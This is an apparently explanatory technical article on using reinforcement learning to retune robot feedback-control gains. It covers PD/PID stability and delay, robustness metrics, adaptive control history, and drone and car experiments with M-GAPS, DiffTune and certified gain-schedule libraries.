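# Reinforcement learning that retunes robot feedback control: robustness gains and risks

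## Feedback loops, gains and what it means to adapt them

A robot's feedback controller measures, many times a second, how far the robot is from where it should be, and commands the motors to reduce the difference. A few numbers, called gains, set how strongly it responds to a given error. Engineers usually choose the gains once, for an expected load and surface, and keep them fixed, even though loads, floors, batteries and gears change. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. It can adapt the controller to these changes by retuning the gains, inferring from recent motion what has changed, or continuing to train on the robot itself. This can keep the robot working when conditions shift, but it can also make the controller worse, and nobody may notice until the robot falls over.

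Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, start with the governor on Watt's steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two weights swing outwards and a linkage closes the throttle, which slows the engine again. The governor works without any information about why the engine sped up. Their modern example is a car that accelerates from 25 to 30 metres per second under a controller that sets the throttle from the speed error and the accumulated speed error. With fixed gains, the car reaches the right speed within about five seconds for masses from 1,000 to 3,000 kg. Fixed gains can therefore handle a good deal of change, and any method that adapts them should be compared with this baseline.

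### One joint, two gains

Underneath most learned robot controllers sits a very simple loop at each joint. The learned part issues a target position, and a PD controller (proportional-derivative) turns the target into a motor torque:

torque = Kp × (target position − position) + Kd × (target velocity − velocity)

Kp is the position gain and Kd the velocity gain. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) describes the result as a virtual spring and damper connecting the joint to its target. The spring pulls only when the joint is off target, so a steady load leaves a steady error. With Kp at 100, a weight that exerts a constant torque of 10 newton-metres holds the joint 0.1 radians (nearly six degrees) off target. A PID controller removes this error by adding a third term, proportional to the accumulated error. The example below leaves out gravity.

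Suppose the joint has inertia J, its resistance to being accelerated, and has to hold still at a fixed target. Then

J × acceleration + Kd × velocity + Kp × (position − target) = 0

and two numbers describe everything the joint does after a nudge. The natural frequency, ω = √(Kp/J), is how fast it would swing to and fro with no damping at all. The damping ratio, ζ = Kd / (2√(Kp × J)), determines whether it swings. Below 1 the joint overshoots and oscillates, above 1 it creeps back, and at exactly 1 (critical damping) it returns as fast as it can without overshooting.

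A joint with an inertia J of 1 kg·m², a position gain of 100 and a velocity gain Kd of 20 has a natural frequency of 10 radians per second and a damping ratio ζ of 1, so it is critically damped. If the robot picks up a load that raises the inertia to 4 kg·m² and the gains stay the same, the natural frequency drops to √(100/4) = 5 radians per second and the damping ratio to 20/(2√400) = 0.5. *Design Criteria*, a text on control design, gives the overshoot as exp(−πζ/√(1−ζ²)), which is now about 16% of every commanded step. Disturbances also die away more slowly, because their decay rate, Kd/2J, falls from 10 per second to 2.5.

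Solving the definitions of ω and ζ for the gains that restore the original response gives Kp = Jω² and Kd = 2ζJω. For an inertia of 4, Kp is 400 and Kd is 80. Both gains rise in proportion to the inertia, and the loaded joint then moves exactly as the empty one did.

Robot builders use these same formulas. *ZEST* (2026), a system that transfers athletic skills to robots, sets its joint gains this way with a damping ratio of 1. The difficulty is deciding what inertia to include in J. *BeyondMimic* (2025), a motion-tracking method for humanoids, counts only the motor's inertia as felt through its gears and aims for 10 hertz. It uses a damping ratio of 2 because leaving out the limb makes the inertia estimate too low. *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates both inertias for a humanoid called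 Themis. At the hip, the motor alone contributes 0.115 kg·m², while the motor and attached links together contribute 0.45, a factor of 3.9 and almost the load in the example. The motor-only recipe gives gains of 455 and 29. With the full inertia, those gains give the hip a natural frequency of about 5 hertz and a damping ratio of about 1, so the omitted limb uses up all the extra damping before the robot carries anything. Li and colleagues used much lower hip gains, 34.8 and 7.1, because high gains on this robot's motors can excite flexing that the model omits and make the hips and knees chatter.

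The inertia at a joint can change even without a load, because a stretched-out arm is harder for the shoulder to turn than a folded one. *Nonlinear control of manipulators*, a textbook chapter, warns that treating the inertia at each joint as constant gives uneven damping across an arm's workspace.

### Stability and robustness

A loop is stable around a target if a robot that starts near the target stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the robot also converges to it. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) defines as a function of the robot's state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the robot moves. If the function strictly decreases whenever the robot is away from the target, the robot must converge to the target.

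We can show that the single joint is stable by tracking its energy, which is the kinetic energy, ½ × J × velocity², plus the energy stored in the virtual spring, ½ × Kp × error². Differentiating this sum and substituting the equation of motion gives a rate of change of −Kd × velocity², which is never positive, whatever the inertia. The rate is zero whenever the joint pauses, but away from the target the spring immediately sets it moving again, so the joint still converges. In this idealised model, then, the load made the joint slow and wobbly but never unstable.

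Delay in real loops undermines this result. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior*, derive the effect of a small delay on a PD loop: to a first approximation, it subtracts the delay times Kp from the velocity gain, and the delay times Kd from the inertia. For the original joint, a delay of 10 milliseconds reduces the damping by 1 from 20 and the inertia by 0.2 from 1, which is tolerable. If the robot puts the load down but keeps the gains at 400 and 80, the same delay reduces the inertia by 0.8, and the approximation is no longer trustworthy. An exact calculation shows that the empty joint becomes unstable once the delay passes about 19 milliseconds. With gains of 100 and 20 the limit would be about 65, so a robot that raises its gains for a load and fails to lower them afterward can be less tolerant of delay than one that never changed them.

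A robot's dynamics are how its motion responds to commands, given its mass, friction, motors and surroundings. A controller is robust if it keeps performing acceptably when the dynamics or disturbances differ from those the designer planned for or the learner trained on. A controller can be optimal without being robust. Vernade and colleagues note that the control literature contains many designs that are optimal for the assumed model but have no stability margin when that model is wrong.

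"More robust" can mean that the robot follows its target with less error, or that it falls, crashes, drops the object or shuts down less often. Papers often merge these two meanings. Tracking error is averaged over runs that produced a measurement, so the average may leave out runs in which the robot collapsed.

*Reinforcement Learning with Inner-loop Dynamics Estimator for Aerial Manipulation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports both tracking error and success rate from hardware tests of a flying robot with an arm. The same learned policy runs on top of different low-level controllers. The version that estimates and cancels unexpected forces had 40.9% less tracking error than the version with PID loops, and its success rate held up better as payload and speed increased. The comparison covers one figure-eight manoeuvre, with no significance tests. *TAM* (2026), which studies robot arms, reports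 tracking error for following a path and success rate for pushing or flipping an object.

*Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a controller trained for robustness through domain randomisation, which means training in simulation over many random values of mass, friction, delay, disturbance and so on. Hovering with no added mass, it had a position error of 0.111 m, the worst in the comparison. It also oscillated so badly that the researchers refused to fly it with payload changes of 7.5%, 15% or 25%, and the results table marks those entries with crosses. Averaging the numbers in that row would give 0.111 m and hide the three missing flights, which are the main result. The researchers attribute this behaviour to the training, in which extreme random forces at every time step produced an overly cautious and twitchy policy.

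Failure can also arrive without much warning from the error. In simulations of robots carrying cargo together, *ACLM* (2026) reports median tracking errors that stay low when the controller has the wrong mass or inertia, and then outright failure when the modelling error reaches about 67%. (The controller there is a conventional predictive one, but nothing about the cliff is peculiar to it.)

Even tracking error alone needs to be broken down by condition, because a controller can reduce it with one payload and increase it with another. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) compares an early version of a learned controller with a classical adaptive one. The learned controller's error was 17% lower with no payload, but 32.5% higher at 0.8 kg, the edge of its training range, and 26% higher at 2 kg. The two controllers' errors were equal at around 0.4 kg, in the middle of the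 training range.

### Policies, rewards and the simulator

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns observations into actions, and the reward is a score for each step. For the example joint, the reward could be minus the squared position error, minus a small penalty for torque. Control engineers flip the sign and call it a cost. The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards slightly less than immediate ones.

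How does it improve a network with millions of possible settings and no equations for the robot? One answer is the policy gradient. The policy produces a probability distribution over actions and samples from it, so the robot does something slightly different each time. When an action leads to a better total than usual from that situation, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the action more likely there, and when the total is worse it does the opposite:

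change in weights ∝ (value of this action − average value here) × gradient of log(probability of this action)

This approach does not require differentiating through the robot's physics, which is a large part of its appeal for robots whose feet and fingers repeatedly make contact with things.

The learning signal is noisy because one action's effect is hard to separate from those of the hundreds that follow it. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates the long-run value of an action, while the policy (the actor) chooses actions. After each step, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate with the reward received plus the critic's estimate for the next step, and adjusts the critic to reduce the difference. The actor learns from the critic's estimates, so it does not have to wait for long trials to finish. Two actor-critic algorithms are very common in robotics.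 Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from data the current policy has just collected. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores old experience and reuses it, which matters when every second of data takes a second of robot time.

This objective does not include stability. Vernade and colleagues state that the designer has to build any safety requirement into the reward, and that the robot may still violate it during learning. The critic's updates can also diverge when the critic is a neural network.

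They also show that a finished policy does not adapt when the robot's dynamics change. They used SAC to train the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, which learned to run after about 200,000 steps. They then froze the policy and, partway through deployment, halved the damping in all six joints, as fresh lubrication might. Performance dropped sharply because the gait was still right but the torques suited the old damping. In this respect a frozen policy is much like a pair of fixed gains, which work for the dynamics they were tuned on and for similar ones. Performance recovered with a model-reference adaptive controller underneath the policy. This controller retunes the joint gains so that the joints behave like a chosen reference model.

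Most training happens in simulation, where falls don't damage hardware and thousands of robots can train at once. Li and colleagues trained their humanoid's walking policy on 4,096 simulated copies of the robot in under six hours. The policy sent joint targets to PD loops 50 times a second.

The policy must then work on a real robot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and physical environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in one policy's score between the two. Besides a wrong mass, the causes they list include gears that wear and develop play, motors that lag behind their commands, battery voltage that drops under load and reduces the maximum torque, and undisclosed filters in the motor electronics. A policy can also earn high scores by exploiting an error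 in the simulator, and those scores don't carry over to the robot. A perfect simulator is out of reach, but Aljalbout and colleagues argue that it is unnecessary as long as the performance gap is small.

Sun and colleagues go further and suggest deliberately entering wrong values in the simulator. Coarse time steps act like a delay in the simulated PD loop, so a simulator with slightly inflated inertia and velocity gain can match the real joint better than one with the measured values. A simulator that matches a robot's behavior therefore may not reveal the robot's true mass.

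When a learned policy commands a feedback controller, the gains alone don't determine how stiffly the robot behaves. Bronars and colleagues trained one policy to hold a pose stiffly with soft gains, by moving the target against the push, and another to yield despite stiff gains. Reinforcement learning found successful policies at every gain setting they tried, provided they retuned the training for each, but stiff, overdamped gains made transfer to the real robot worse. Changing the gains after training changes the effect of each of the policy's actions. In the loaded-joint example, changing them to 400 and 80 is correct because it restores the response the policy trained with. If the load is misjudged, the same change makes the joint respond in a way the policy has never encountered.

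### Adaptive control before reinforcement learning

Engineers wanted controllers that adjust themselves long before they could use neural networks for the task. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) trace to 1957 an early definition of an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Aircraft motivated this work because they fly in a wide range of conditions, and a single set of gains would limit them to a small part of that range.

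Gain scheduling is the simplest remedy. The designer calculates gains for several operating conditions in advance, and the controller looks up the set that matches the current ones, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed. For the joint, a schedule needs only two rows, with gains of 100 and 20 for an inertia of 1 and gains of 400 and 80 for an inertia of 4. At an inertia of 2.5, interpolation gives 250 and 50, which is exactly right because the ideal gains are proportional to the inertia. An engineer can test every row before the robot moves. But the robot has to measure its load, and nothing in the scheme corrects a wrong table.

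The MIT rule, which Whitaker and colleagues published in 1958, needs no table. It compares the machine's output with the output of a reference model, a description of how the machine ought to respond, and calls the difference e. Then it adjusts a controller parameter θ continuously:

rate of change of θ = −k × e × (∂e/∂θ)

The right-hand side is k times the downhill slope of ½e², so the parameter moves in the direction that reduces the squared error, and k sets how fast. Suppose the reference model puts the joint at 0.5 radians, but the loaded joint has only reached 0.4. The error is −0.1. A higher position gain would have moved the joint further, so ∂e/∂θ is positive. The minus sign in the rule then makes the right-hand side positive, and the gain increases. In practice the designer has to approximate ∂e/∂θ, because it depends on the dynamics that have changed. Annaswamy and Fradkov report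 that engineers soon found the rule could make a loop unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the error.

Like the policy gradient, the MIT rule moves parameters along a slope. Sutton, Barto and Williams stated the connection in the title of their 1992 paper, *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*. In practice, the MIT rule adjusts a few parameters using the current error, and it requires some idea of how each parameter affects that error. Policy gradients adjust a whole network using long-run reward. They don't require that knowledge, but they need more trials as a result.

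### What to change, and when

The designer of such a controller must decide what the learner may change. The learner could set the gains, ideally arriving at 400 and 80 for the loaded joint. This keeps the PD structure, and the designer can cap the range of the gains. In contact tasks, it is more natural to adjust the impedance, the stiffness and damping with which the robot resists being pushed off its target. Impedance is often set at the hand rather than at each joint, and its best value depends on what the hand is touching as well as on the load. Alternatively, the PD gains can stay at 100 and 20 while the learner adds a correction to the torque. On the loaded joint, a perfect correction would supply the missing 300 times the position error plus 60 times the velocity error. Limiting the size of the correction also limits the damage it can do. Finally, the learner can change the whole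 policy, which gives it the most freedom but leaves an engineer with less structure to inspect than the other options.

The other decision is when to make the change. If all of it happens before deployment, the robot gets one fixed controller for every load. For the joint, a position gain of 100 and a velocity gain of 40 would work. The damping ratio is 2 when the joint is empty and 1 when it is loaded, so the joint never overshoots, but it is sluggish when empty.

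A policy with memory can do better without any change to its weights. If a torque of 10 newton-metres used to produce an acceleration of 10 radians per second squared and now produces 2.5, the inertia has risen from 1 to 4 kilogram square metres. A network that reads the last fraction of a second of commands and motion can detect this change and respond differently. But it learned its responses in training, so there is little reason to expect it to respond sensibly to a change unlike anything in the simulator.

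On-robot fine-tuning, which updates the weights on the robot itself, removes that restriction in principle. However, it takes up robot time and wears the hardware, and every update puts an untested controller on the robot.

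## Retuning controller gains while the robot works

A learner that retunes gains leaves the feedback law in place and changes only the numbers in it. Its designer must decide which gains it may change, what cost it should reduce, how it uses experience to choose changes, how often it makes them, and how far the gains may move.

For the loaded joint, the learner could adjust Kp and Kd to minimize the squared position error plus a small torque penalty. Separate limits on each gain don't rule out bad combinations. Letting Kp range from 100 to 400 and Kd from 20 to 80 covers the right settings for both the empty joint and the loaded one, but it also allows a Kp of 400 with a Kd of 20, which gives the loaded joint a damping ratio of 0.25 and an overshoot of 44%.

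### A PID controller as the policy

Reinforcement learning can treat a controller's gains as actions or as weights. When gains are actions, a neural network takes in the robot's state and outputs new gains while the robot runs, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Gain Tuning in Control of Teleoperation Manipulators* (2026) proposes for remotely operated arms. In the other approach, the controller itself is the policy, and training changes its gains.

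Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, worked out the second version. The actor in their actor-critic method is an ordinary PID controller:

command = kp × error + ki × accumulated error + kd × rate of change of error

This is also a neural network with one layer and three weights. The critic is still a deep network. The gains then move by

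change in gains ∝ (slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the command) × (error, accumulated error, rate of change)

If the error is positive and the critic's estimate rises with the command, kp increases in proportion to the error. An engineer can start training from gains that already work and read the learned gains at the end, which is much harder when the actor is a deep network.

Lawrence and colleagues added a fourth weight for actuators, such as valves or motors, that hit their limits. At the limit, the accumulated error keeps growing with no effect, and the controller then takes too long to back off. The extra term feeds the excess back into the command, and its weight sets how fast the controller recovers. This weight has no effect and zero gradient until the actuator saturates, so training has to push the actuator into its limits. Other gains have a milder version of this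 problem. A drone that only hovers collects little information about the gains it needs for fast turns.

Lawrence and colleagues also tested how often to update the gains, using a simulated process with a one-second delay and 0.1-second steps. They updated at every step, every tenth step, or once per episode of up to 200 steps. All three schedules ended with roughly the same gains. The two faster ones levelled off sooner and performed best after the equivalent of about 25 minutes, with a deliberately small learning rate. But when the gains were updated at every step, they passed through unstable values early on and the reward dipped. Lawrence and colleagues describe the method as inherently stabilising during training as well as after it, but this early instability is a counterexample. They recommend avoiding updates at every step where possible, partly because switching between sets of gains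 can destabilise a loop even when each set is stable on its own.

None of this involved a robot. The 2024 survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* describes a later laboratory test in which a PID controller, again serving as the actor, regulated the flow into two water tanks while a PC updated its gains. According to the survey, such physical tests are few and tend to involve PID tuning or other small problems.

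### A gradient at every step

A drone that has just picked up a parcel needs new gains in less than 25 minutes. The critic has to learn from rewards how commands affect the machine, which the engineer usually already knows roughly. Preiss, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization*, use this knowledge on real hardware. Their algorithm, M-GAPS (Memoryless Gradient-based Adaptive Policy Selection), uses an approximate dynamics model to calculate which direction to adjust each gain. It adjusts all of them 500 times a second during a single flight with no resets.

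The calculation depends on the sensitivity, which is how much the robot's present state would differ if a gain had been slightly higher all along. Write x for the state, θ for the gains, u = π(x, θ) for the controller's command, g(x, u) for the model's next state and f(x, u) for the cost. The sensitivity y starts at zero, and at each step

next y = (∂g/∂x + ∂g/∂u × ∂π/∂x) × y + ∂g/∂u × ∂π/∂θ

The last term is the immediate effect of a gain: a different gain gives a different command, which shifts the next state. The bracket carries older effects forward, because it describes how the robot and its controller together turn a shift in the present state into a shift in the next one. The gradient of the current cost is

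G = (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u × ∂π/∂x) × y + ∂f/∂u × ∂π/∂θ

and the gains take a small step downhill:

next θ = θ − η × G

In each cycle, the robot issues a command, measures its new state, evaluates the derivatives at that state, calculates G, changes the gains and updates y. The learning rate η is the algorithm's only setting. The model supplies only the derivatives, so its errors can skew the direction of a gain update but can't accumulate into a false predicted flight path.

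A boat holding its position in a current of 1 metre per second makes a small example. A hundred times a second, it commands a speed of −k times its position error x. With k at 10 it settles 0.1 metres off its mark. The sensitivity follows

next y = 0.9 × y − 0.01 × x

and settles at −0.01, meaning that raising k by 1 would bring the boat about a centimetre closer. If the cost is x², the gradient is 2 × 0.1 × (−0.01) = −0.002, so k goes up. The current appears nowhere in the sensitivity equation, because a constant push has no derivative. The boat's controller can respond correctly to a current that its model leaves out.

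In this example, retuning can also push the gain too high. With a steady current, a higher gain always reduces x², so k keeps rising. At k = 200 the loop is on the edge of instability even in this idealised model, and a real boat with delays would reach that point at a much lower gain. The designer has to counter this rise through the cost function or the bounds.

When the cost function is half the squared error, M-GAPS is very close to the MIT rule, but it calculates the sensitivity from a model along the path the robot actually takes. It also works with any differentiable cost function.

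Strictly speaking, the recursion is wrong because it treats the current gains as if they had been in force from the start, when they have changed at every step. Re-simulating the whole flight after each change would fix this, but the amount of computation would grow without limit. The recursion does little harm if old effects fade quickly in the loop and the gains change slowly. In the boat, each step multiplies old effects by 0.9, so only about half a percent of an effect remains after half a second.

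The formal version of this condition is contractiveness. For any gains the learner may use, two copies of the robot that start in different states must converge towards each other exponentially fast. In practice, every candidate setting must already stabilise the robot. *Online Adaptive Policy Selection in Time-Varying Systems* (2022), which introduced the forerunner GAPS, lists this requirement as a limitation.

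*Online Policy Optimization in Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Lin, Preiss and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for M-GAPS when contractiveness holds. For nonlinear robots, the guarantee limits the "local regret", which is the squared gradient of an idealised cost, summed over time. Low local regret means that the gains stay near settings that small changes can't improve, though those settings may still be poor. The paper's version of M-GAPS includes an estimator that corrects the model during operation and a projection that moves the gains back into a permitted set after every update. The estimator only has to be accurate along the path the robot follows. The drone version drops both parts. Its gains had no upper bound, and Preiss and colleagues only conjecture that the drone's controller is contractive.

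### Ten gains on a 39-gram drone

The drone was a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor (four-rotor aircraft) with a 168-megahertz processor that ran everything on board. Its controller had an outer loop, which turned position error, velocity error and accumulated position error into a desired thrust, and an inner loop, which tilted the body to match. The two loops had five kinds of gain, each with one value for the two horizontal axes and another for the vertical, so there were ten numbers to tune.

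In the expert's settings, the largest gain is about 1,000 and the smallest about 1, so a step of 0.5 would barely change the largest but would change the smallest by about half. The gradients make this worse. Preiss and colleagues observed that the cost's sensitivity to a gain k is roughly proportional to 1/k, which gives the smallest gains the biggest steps. They therefore tuned the logarithms of the gains. The slope with respect to log k is k times the slope with respect to k, which cancels the imbalance. Equal steps in log k also change every gain by the same percentage, and no gain can become negative.

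Their cost function is mostly squared position error, with tiny weights on velocity error, rotation-rate error and control effort. The team found by experiment the smallest weights that kept the drone from rocking, so tuning the ten gains automatically still required tuning the cost function by hand. They also put a smooth limit on the angular acceleration the inner loop can request. Without it, a large tilt error can produce commands that require some motors to stop, and the drone loses stability and height.

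Preiss and colleagues compared M-GAPS with two methods that change the gains only between episodes, which are fixed stretches of flight. One of them, DiffTune, uses the same sensitivity recursion as M-GAPS, but it adds up the gradient over each episode, then changes the gains once and resets the sensitivity to zero.

In *DiffTune*, Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2022) had already tried this method on a quadrotor with 12 gains. After each seven-second recording, a laptop calculated new gains, changing each by at most 10%. When the drone flew a circle at 3 metres per second, its average error fell from 61.8 to 17.7 cm in ten trials. At 2 metres per second, however, it began to oscillate after the seventh trial, and the team went back to the last gains that had given smooth flight. A 10% limit slows the approach to a bad setting but doesn't prevent it, because seven such steps can nearly double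 a gain or more than halve it.

Cheng and colleagues' results are also a good argument for tuning during flight, because no single setting was good at every speed. At 3 metres per second, gains tuned at 1 metre per second had an error of 72.8 cm, compared with 15.4 cm for gains tuned at 3 metres per second and 28.6 cm for hand-tuned gains. They also combined tuning with an adaptive controller that estimates unexpected forces and cancels them. At 2 metres per second, tuning alone cut the error from 27.5 to 10.7 cm, the adaptive controller alone cut it to 25.1 cm, and the two together cut it to 6.9 cm. Cancelling the disturbance reduces the error directly and also improves the tuning by making the model's gradients more accurate.

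The model-free method in the comparison was One-Point Residual Feedback (OPRF), from Zhang and Ji (2020), in *Boosting One-Point Derivative-Free Online Optimization via Residual Feedback*. It adds a small random change, ε × h, to all the gains at once, flies an episode, and compares the total cost J with the previous episode's:

next θ = θ − (η/ε) × (J − previous J) × h

If the cost rose, the gains move away from the direction just tried, and if it fell, they move further in that direction. Using the difference between two costs makes the estimate much less noisy than using one cost. But each episode produces only one number for adjusting ten gains, and the cost may have changed for reasons unrelated to h.

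OPRF varies the gains because varying the commands, the more usual approach, doesn't work here. At 500 Hz, each random change that an algorithm like PPO makes to the commands lasts two milliseconds, and the next is as likely to oppose it as to reinforce it. The drone responds too slowly to follow these changes, so they average out before they affect its path, and the learner can't link them to the cost. A change in gains that lasts a whole episode does have a visible effect.

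### What happened in flight

For the first test, Preiss and colleagues halved the gains that an expert had spent several days tuning by hand, and flew a fast, tilted figure-eight. M-GAPS was close to the expert's performance after two or three laps (8 to 12 seconds).

DiffTune also came close to the expert's performance with the right episode length. It didn't improve during the first lap, but its first update brought it near the expert's level. The best episodes lasted two or four seconds, which correspond to half a lap and a full lap of a symmetrical course. With the worst episode length, DiffTune was still falling further behind the expert when the test ended. A robot doing a non-repeating job has no lap on which to base the episode length. The large gain changes between episodes also made the drone jitter visibly, although the position data didn't show it.

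OPRF, the model-free method, improved somewhat but accumulated much more cost than either of the others, even with the episode length that had suited DiffTune best. The best method on hardware used a dynamics model. A common argument for reinforcement learning is that it needs no system identification or expert knowledge, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Gain Tuning in Control of Teleoperation Manipulators* counts this as an advantage of its method, but on the drone, tuning without that knowledge took longer. OPRF is only one simple model-free method, though. Preiss and colleagues left out actor-critic algorithms because they require many design decisions, so the test doesn't show how those would have done.

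The next two tests changed the conditions but not the model. In the first, the team attached a cardboard panel to the drone as a sail and flew it back and forth in front of three household fans, which they switched on or off every 12 seconds. M-GAPS had substantially lower error than the expert's fixed gains, whether the fans were on or off. Several gains shifted at each switch, and the horizontal position gain nearly cycled with the fans.

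Then they attached a 23 g steel weight to the 39 g drone, which increased its mass by about 60% and brought it near its thrust limit. M-GAPS again had much lower error than the fixed gains. The vertical position gain, which had barely changed in the wind, changed most. The tuner was evidently responding to the particular disturbance, even though its model still used the old mass.

Both tests compared retuning with fixed gains that the expert had chosen for calmer conditions. They show that retuning beats leaving those gains unchanged, but not that it beats a force-cancelling adaptive controller like the one Cheng and colleagues used, which might handle a constant weight just as well.

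In the last test, a 1:6-scale car drove in a circle of 2.2 metres radius, on grass and concrete, at just over one metre per second. M-GAPS tuned five steering and throttle gains, and the tracking error fell about fivefold within ten seconds. The starting gains came from limited manual tuning, so part of that improvement reflects a poor starting point. But many people would probably use such a tool this way, to get a new robot working decently in an afternoon.

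### Contacts and other jumps

M-GAPS and DiffTune require differentiable dynamics, which Preiss and colleagues say walking robots may not have. When a foot lands, the force on it jumps from zero to a large value almost instantly. The derivative of that force is zero just before landing, so the gradient gives no information about the coming impact, and just after landing the derivative can be enormous. Cheng and colleagues raise the same concern about dexterous hands and motors at their limits.

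Better contact models may remove part of this obstacle. *DiffContact* (2026) derives usable gradients through contact and uses them to train walking policies in simulation. Training a trotting or pacing policy took 108 seconds on a desktop computer. The policies then ran on a 45 kg four-legged robot without further training, and one kept it walking through intermittent slips. However, all the learning happened before deployment, and no gain changed on the robot. A tuner running on the robot would have to calculate the same derivatives from measured positions, where an error of a few millimetres can decide whether a foot counts as touching the ground. (How stiff a robot should be once it is in contact is a separate question.)

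### Choosing from a checked list

The methods described so far let the gains vary continuously, but none guarantees stability. Zahed, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control*, gave up continuous variation to get a guarantee. In their form of gain scheduling, an engineer prepares a finite library of gain sets in advance, and a deep Q-network learns which one to use. This neural network estimates the long-run reward of each set in the current state and selects the set with the highest estimate, although during training it sometimes selects one at random.

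Each entry holds 14 gains, for errors in position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) and for heading. Some gains vary by a factor of 1.5 across the library and others by about 5. Every entry must belong to an "admissible set" defined by two conditions: the tracking errors must die away when the gains are held constant, and a drone that starts inside a chosen safe region of states must never leave it.

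A Lyapunov function links the two. Write z for the list of tracking errors and A for the matrix that determines how they evolve under a given gain set. The candidate function is V = zᵀPz, where P is a matrix that weights the errors against one another, and the requirement is

AᵀP + PA ≤ −Q

for some positive definite matrix Q. Then V falls whenever the errors are large compared with the sharpness of the path the drone has to follow. The safe region is the set of states where V is below some limit. On the edge of that region V can't increase, so the drone stays inside.

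Zahed and colleagues guard against the switching problem that Lawrence and colleagues warned about by requiring the network to keep each new set of gains for a minimum time. Rastgoftar and Zahed (2026) give this minimum as N_d sampling intervals in *Deep Q-Learning-Based Gain Scheduling for Nonlinear Quadcopter Dynamics*, an earlier version of the work. A long enough hold can preserve stability, but the length needed depends on the gain sets, and Zahed and colleagues neither state the length they used nor derive one.

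A single Lyapunov function for the whole library would make the holding time unnecessary. If one P satisfied the inequality for every entry, V would fall whichever entry was active, and a switch couldn't raise it. The April study doesn't establish this. Its proof assumes that a suitable P exists for a given gain set and treats the safe region as common to all of them. Zahed and colleagues never calculate P or check it across the library. They provide only a list of gains that are each stable when held fixed. Their reward also includes a large penalty for leaving the safe region, which would be unnecessary if the guarantee held.

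The evidence comes from a simulation of a 1.5 kg quadrotor flying to a hover point. It arrived smoothly, with high gains early on and lower ones near the target, but there is no comparison with fixed gains. The network adapted to the phase of the manoeuvre, but the drone's mass never changed, so the simulation didn't test whether the network could adapt to a new payload.

In September 2026, largely the same team supplied the missing step in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026). They found one P for all 81 gain sets in a new library, so the guarantee holds for any sequence of choices, including random ones during training. The guarantee assumes an exact model, no delay and motors that never saturate. The same calculation found no common P for a wider library, even though each of its gain sets was also stable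 by itself. Another kind of proof might still cover the wider library. The gain ranges in the April study fit the spread of the narrower library, so a common P may well exist for them too.

Both libraries worked in ideal simulated flights. With a sensing delay of 60 milliseconds, the learner using the certified library stayed safe in every run, while the learner using the wider library stayed safe in only 2% of runs. The certificate may not be the reason, because the wider library also contains much higher gains, which tolerate less delay. Its position gains reach about 6.6 times the nominal value, compared with 2.1 times in the certified library. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no controller was safe.

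The benefit of the learned choice was modest. In ideal conditions, it reduced the hover error by 17.9%, from 13.3 to 10.9 millimetres, compared with using the library's middle entry throughout. When Tsai and colleagues changed the simulated drone's mass, inertia and motor strength, both controllers stayed safe but mostly missed the arrival deadline. The learned controller met it in 22.5% of runs and the fixed one in 20%. Among the runs that arrived, the learned controller's error was 27% higher. In a wind of 2 metres per second, it had less error than the fixed gains but met the deadline in 82% of runs, compared with 100% for the fixed gains. These results support using learned scheduling to fly a known drone more precisely, but they give little reason to expect it to handle an altered drone better than fixed gains do.

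With a common P, designers are free to choose the holding time. Increasing it from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds reduced switching by 46% and kept most of the improvement in accuracy, but much of that improvement was lost at 0.5 seconds.

### Which route suits which robot

M-GAPS has the best hardware evidence for adapting to changed conditions. It suits a robot that moves smoothly, has a rough differentiable model and starts from stable gains, provided the changes last ten seconds or so. Someone still has to choose a good cost function and add bounds, because the tested version has no bounds.

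DiffTune better suits a robot that repeats the same task, because its pauses let an engineer check each new set of gains before the robot uses it. The engineer can also restore the previous set, as Cheng and colleagues did after their seventh trial. Model-free tuning remains an option for machines that nobody can model even roughly. These machines must be slow or cheap enough to survive many poor trials, which is truer of a water tank than a drone.

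The library suits cases where an engineer has to approve every gain set before the robot moves. It can't produce a gain set that nobody thought of, which is the reason to use it and also its main limitation. No flight test has supported it so far.

A builder might be able to tune gains continuously and still keep a certificate. For a fixed P, the inequality above is linear in the gains, so any weighted average of certified gain sets also satisfies it. A tuner like M-GAPS could then move anywhere in the region between the 81 sets, and the projection in Lin and colleagues' theory would bring it back whenever an update landed outside. The projection would have to act on the gains themselves, because the region is not generally convex in their logarithms. Tsai and colleagues list continuous choices as future work. But the certificate would still assume the nominal drone, and a weight like the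 one on the Crazyflie would violate that assumption at take-off.

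## Changing stiffness and damping during contact

If a robot hand's target lies 5 mm inside a tabletop, the hand can't reach it, and the controller turns the remaining error into a steady push. During contact, the gains therefore determine how hard the robot presses as well as how accurately it moves. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that accurate positioning and gentle force conflict here, which is why most learned controllers for contact output targets or impedances instead of raw torques.

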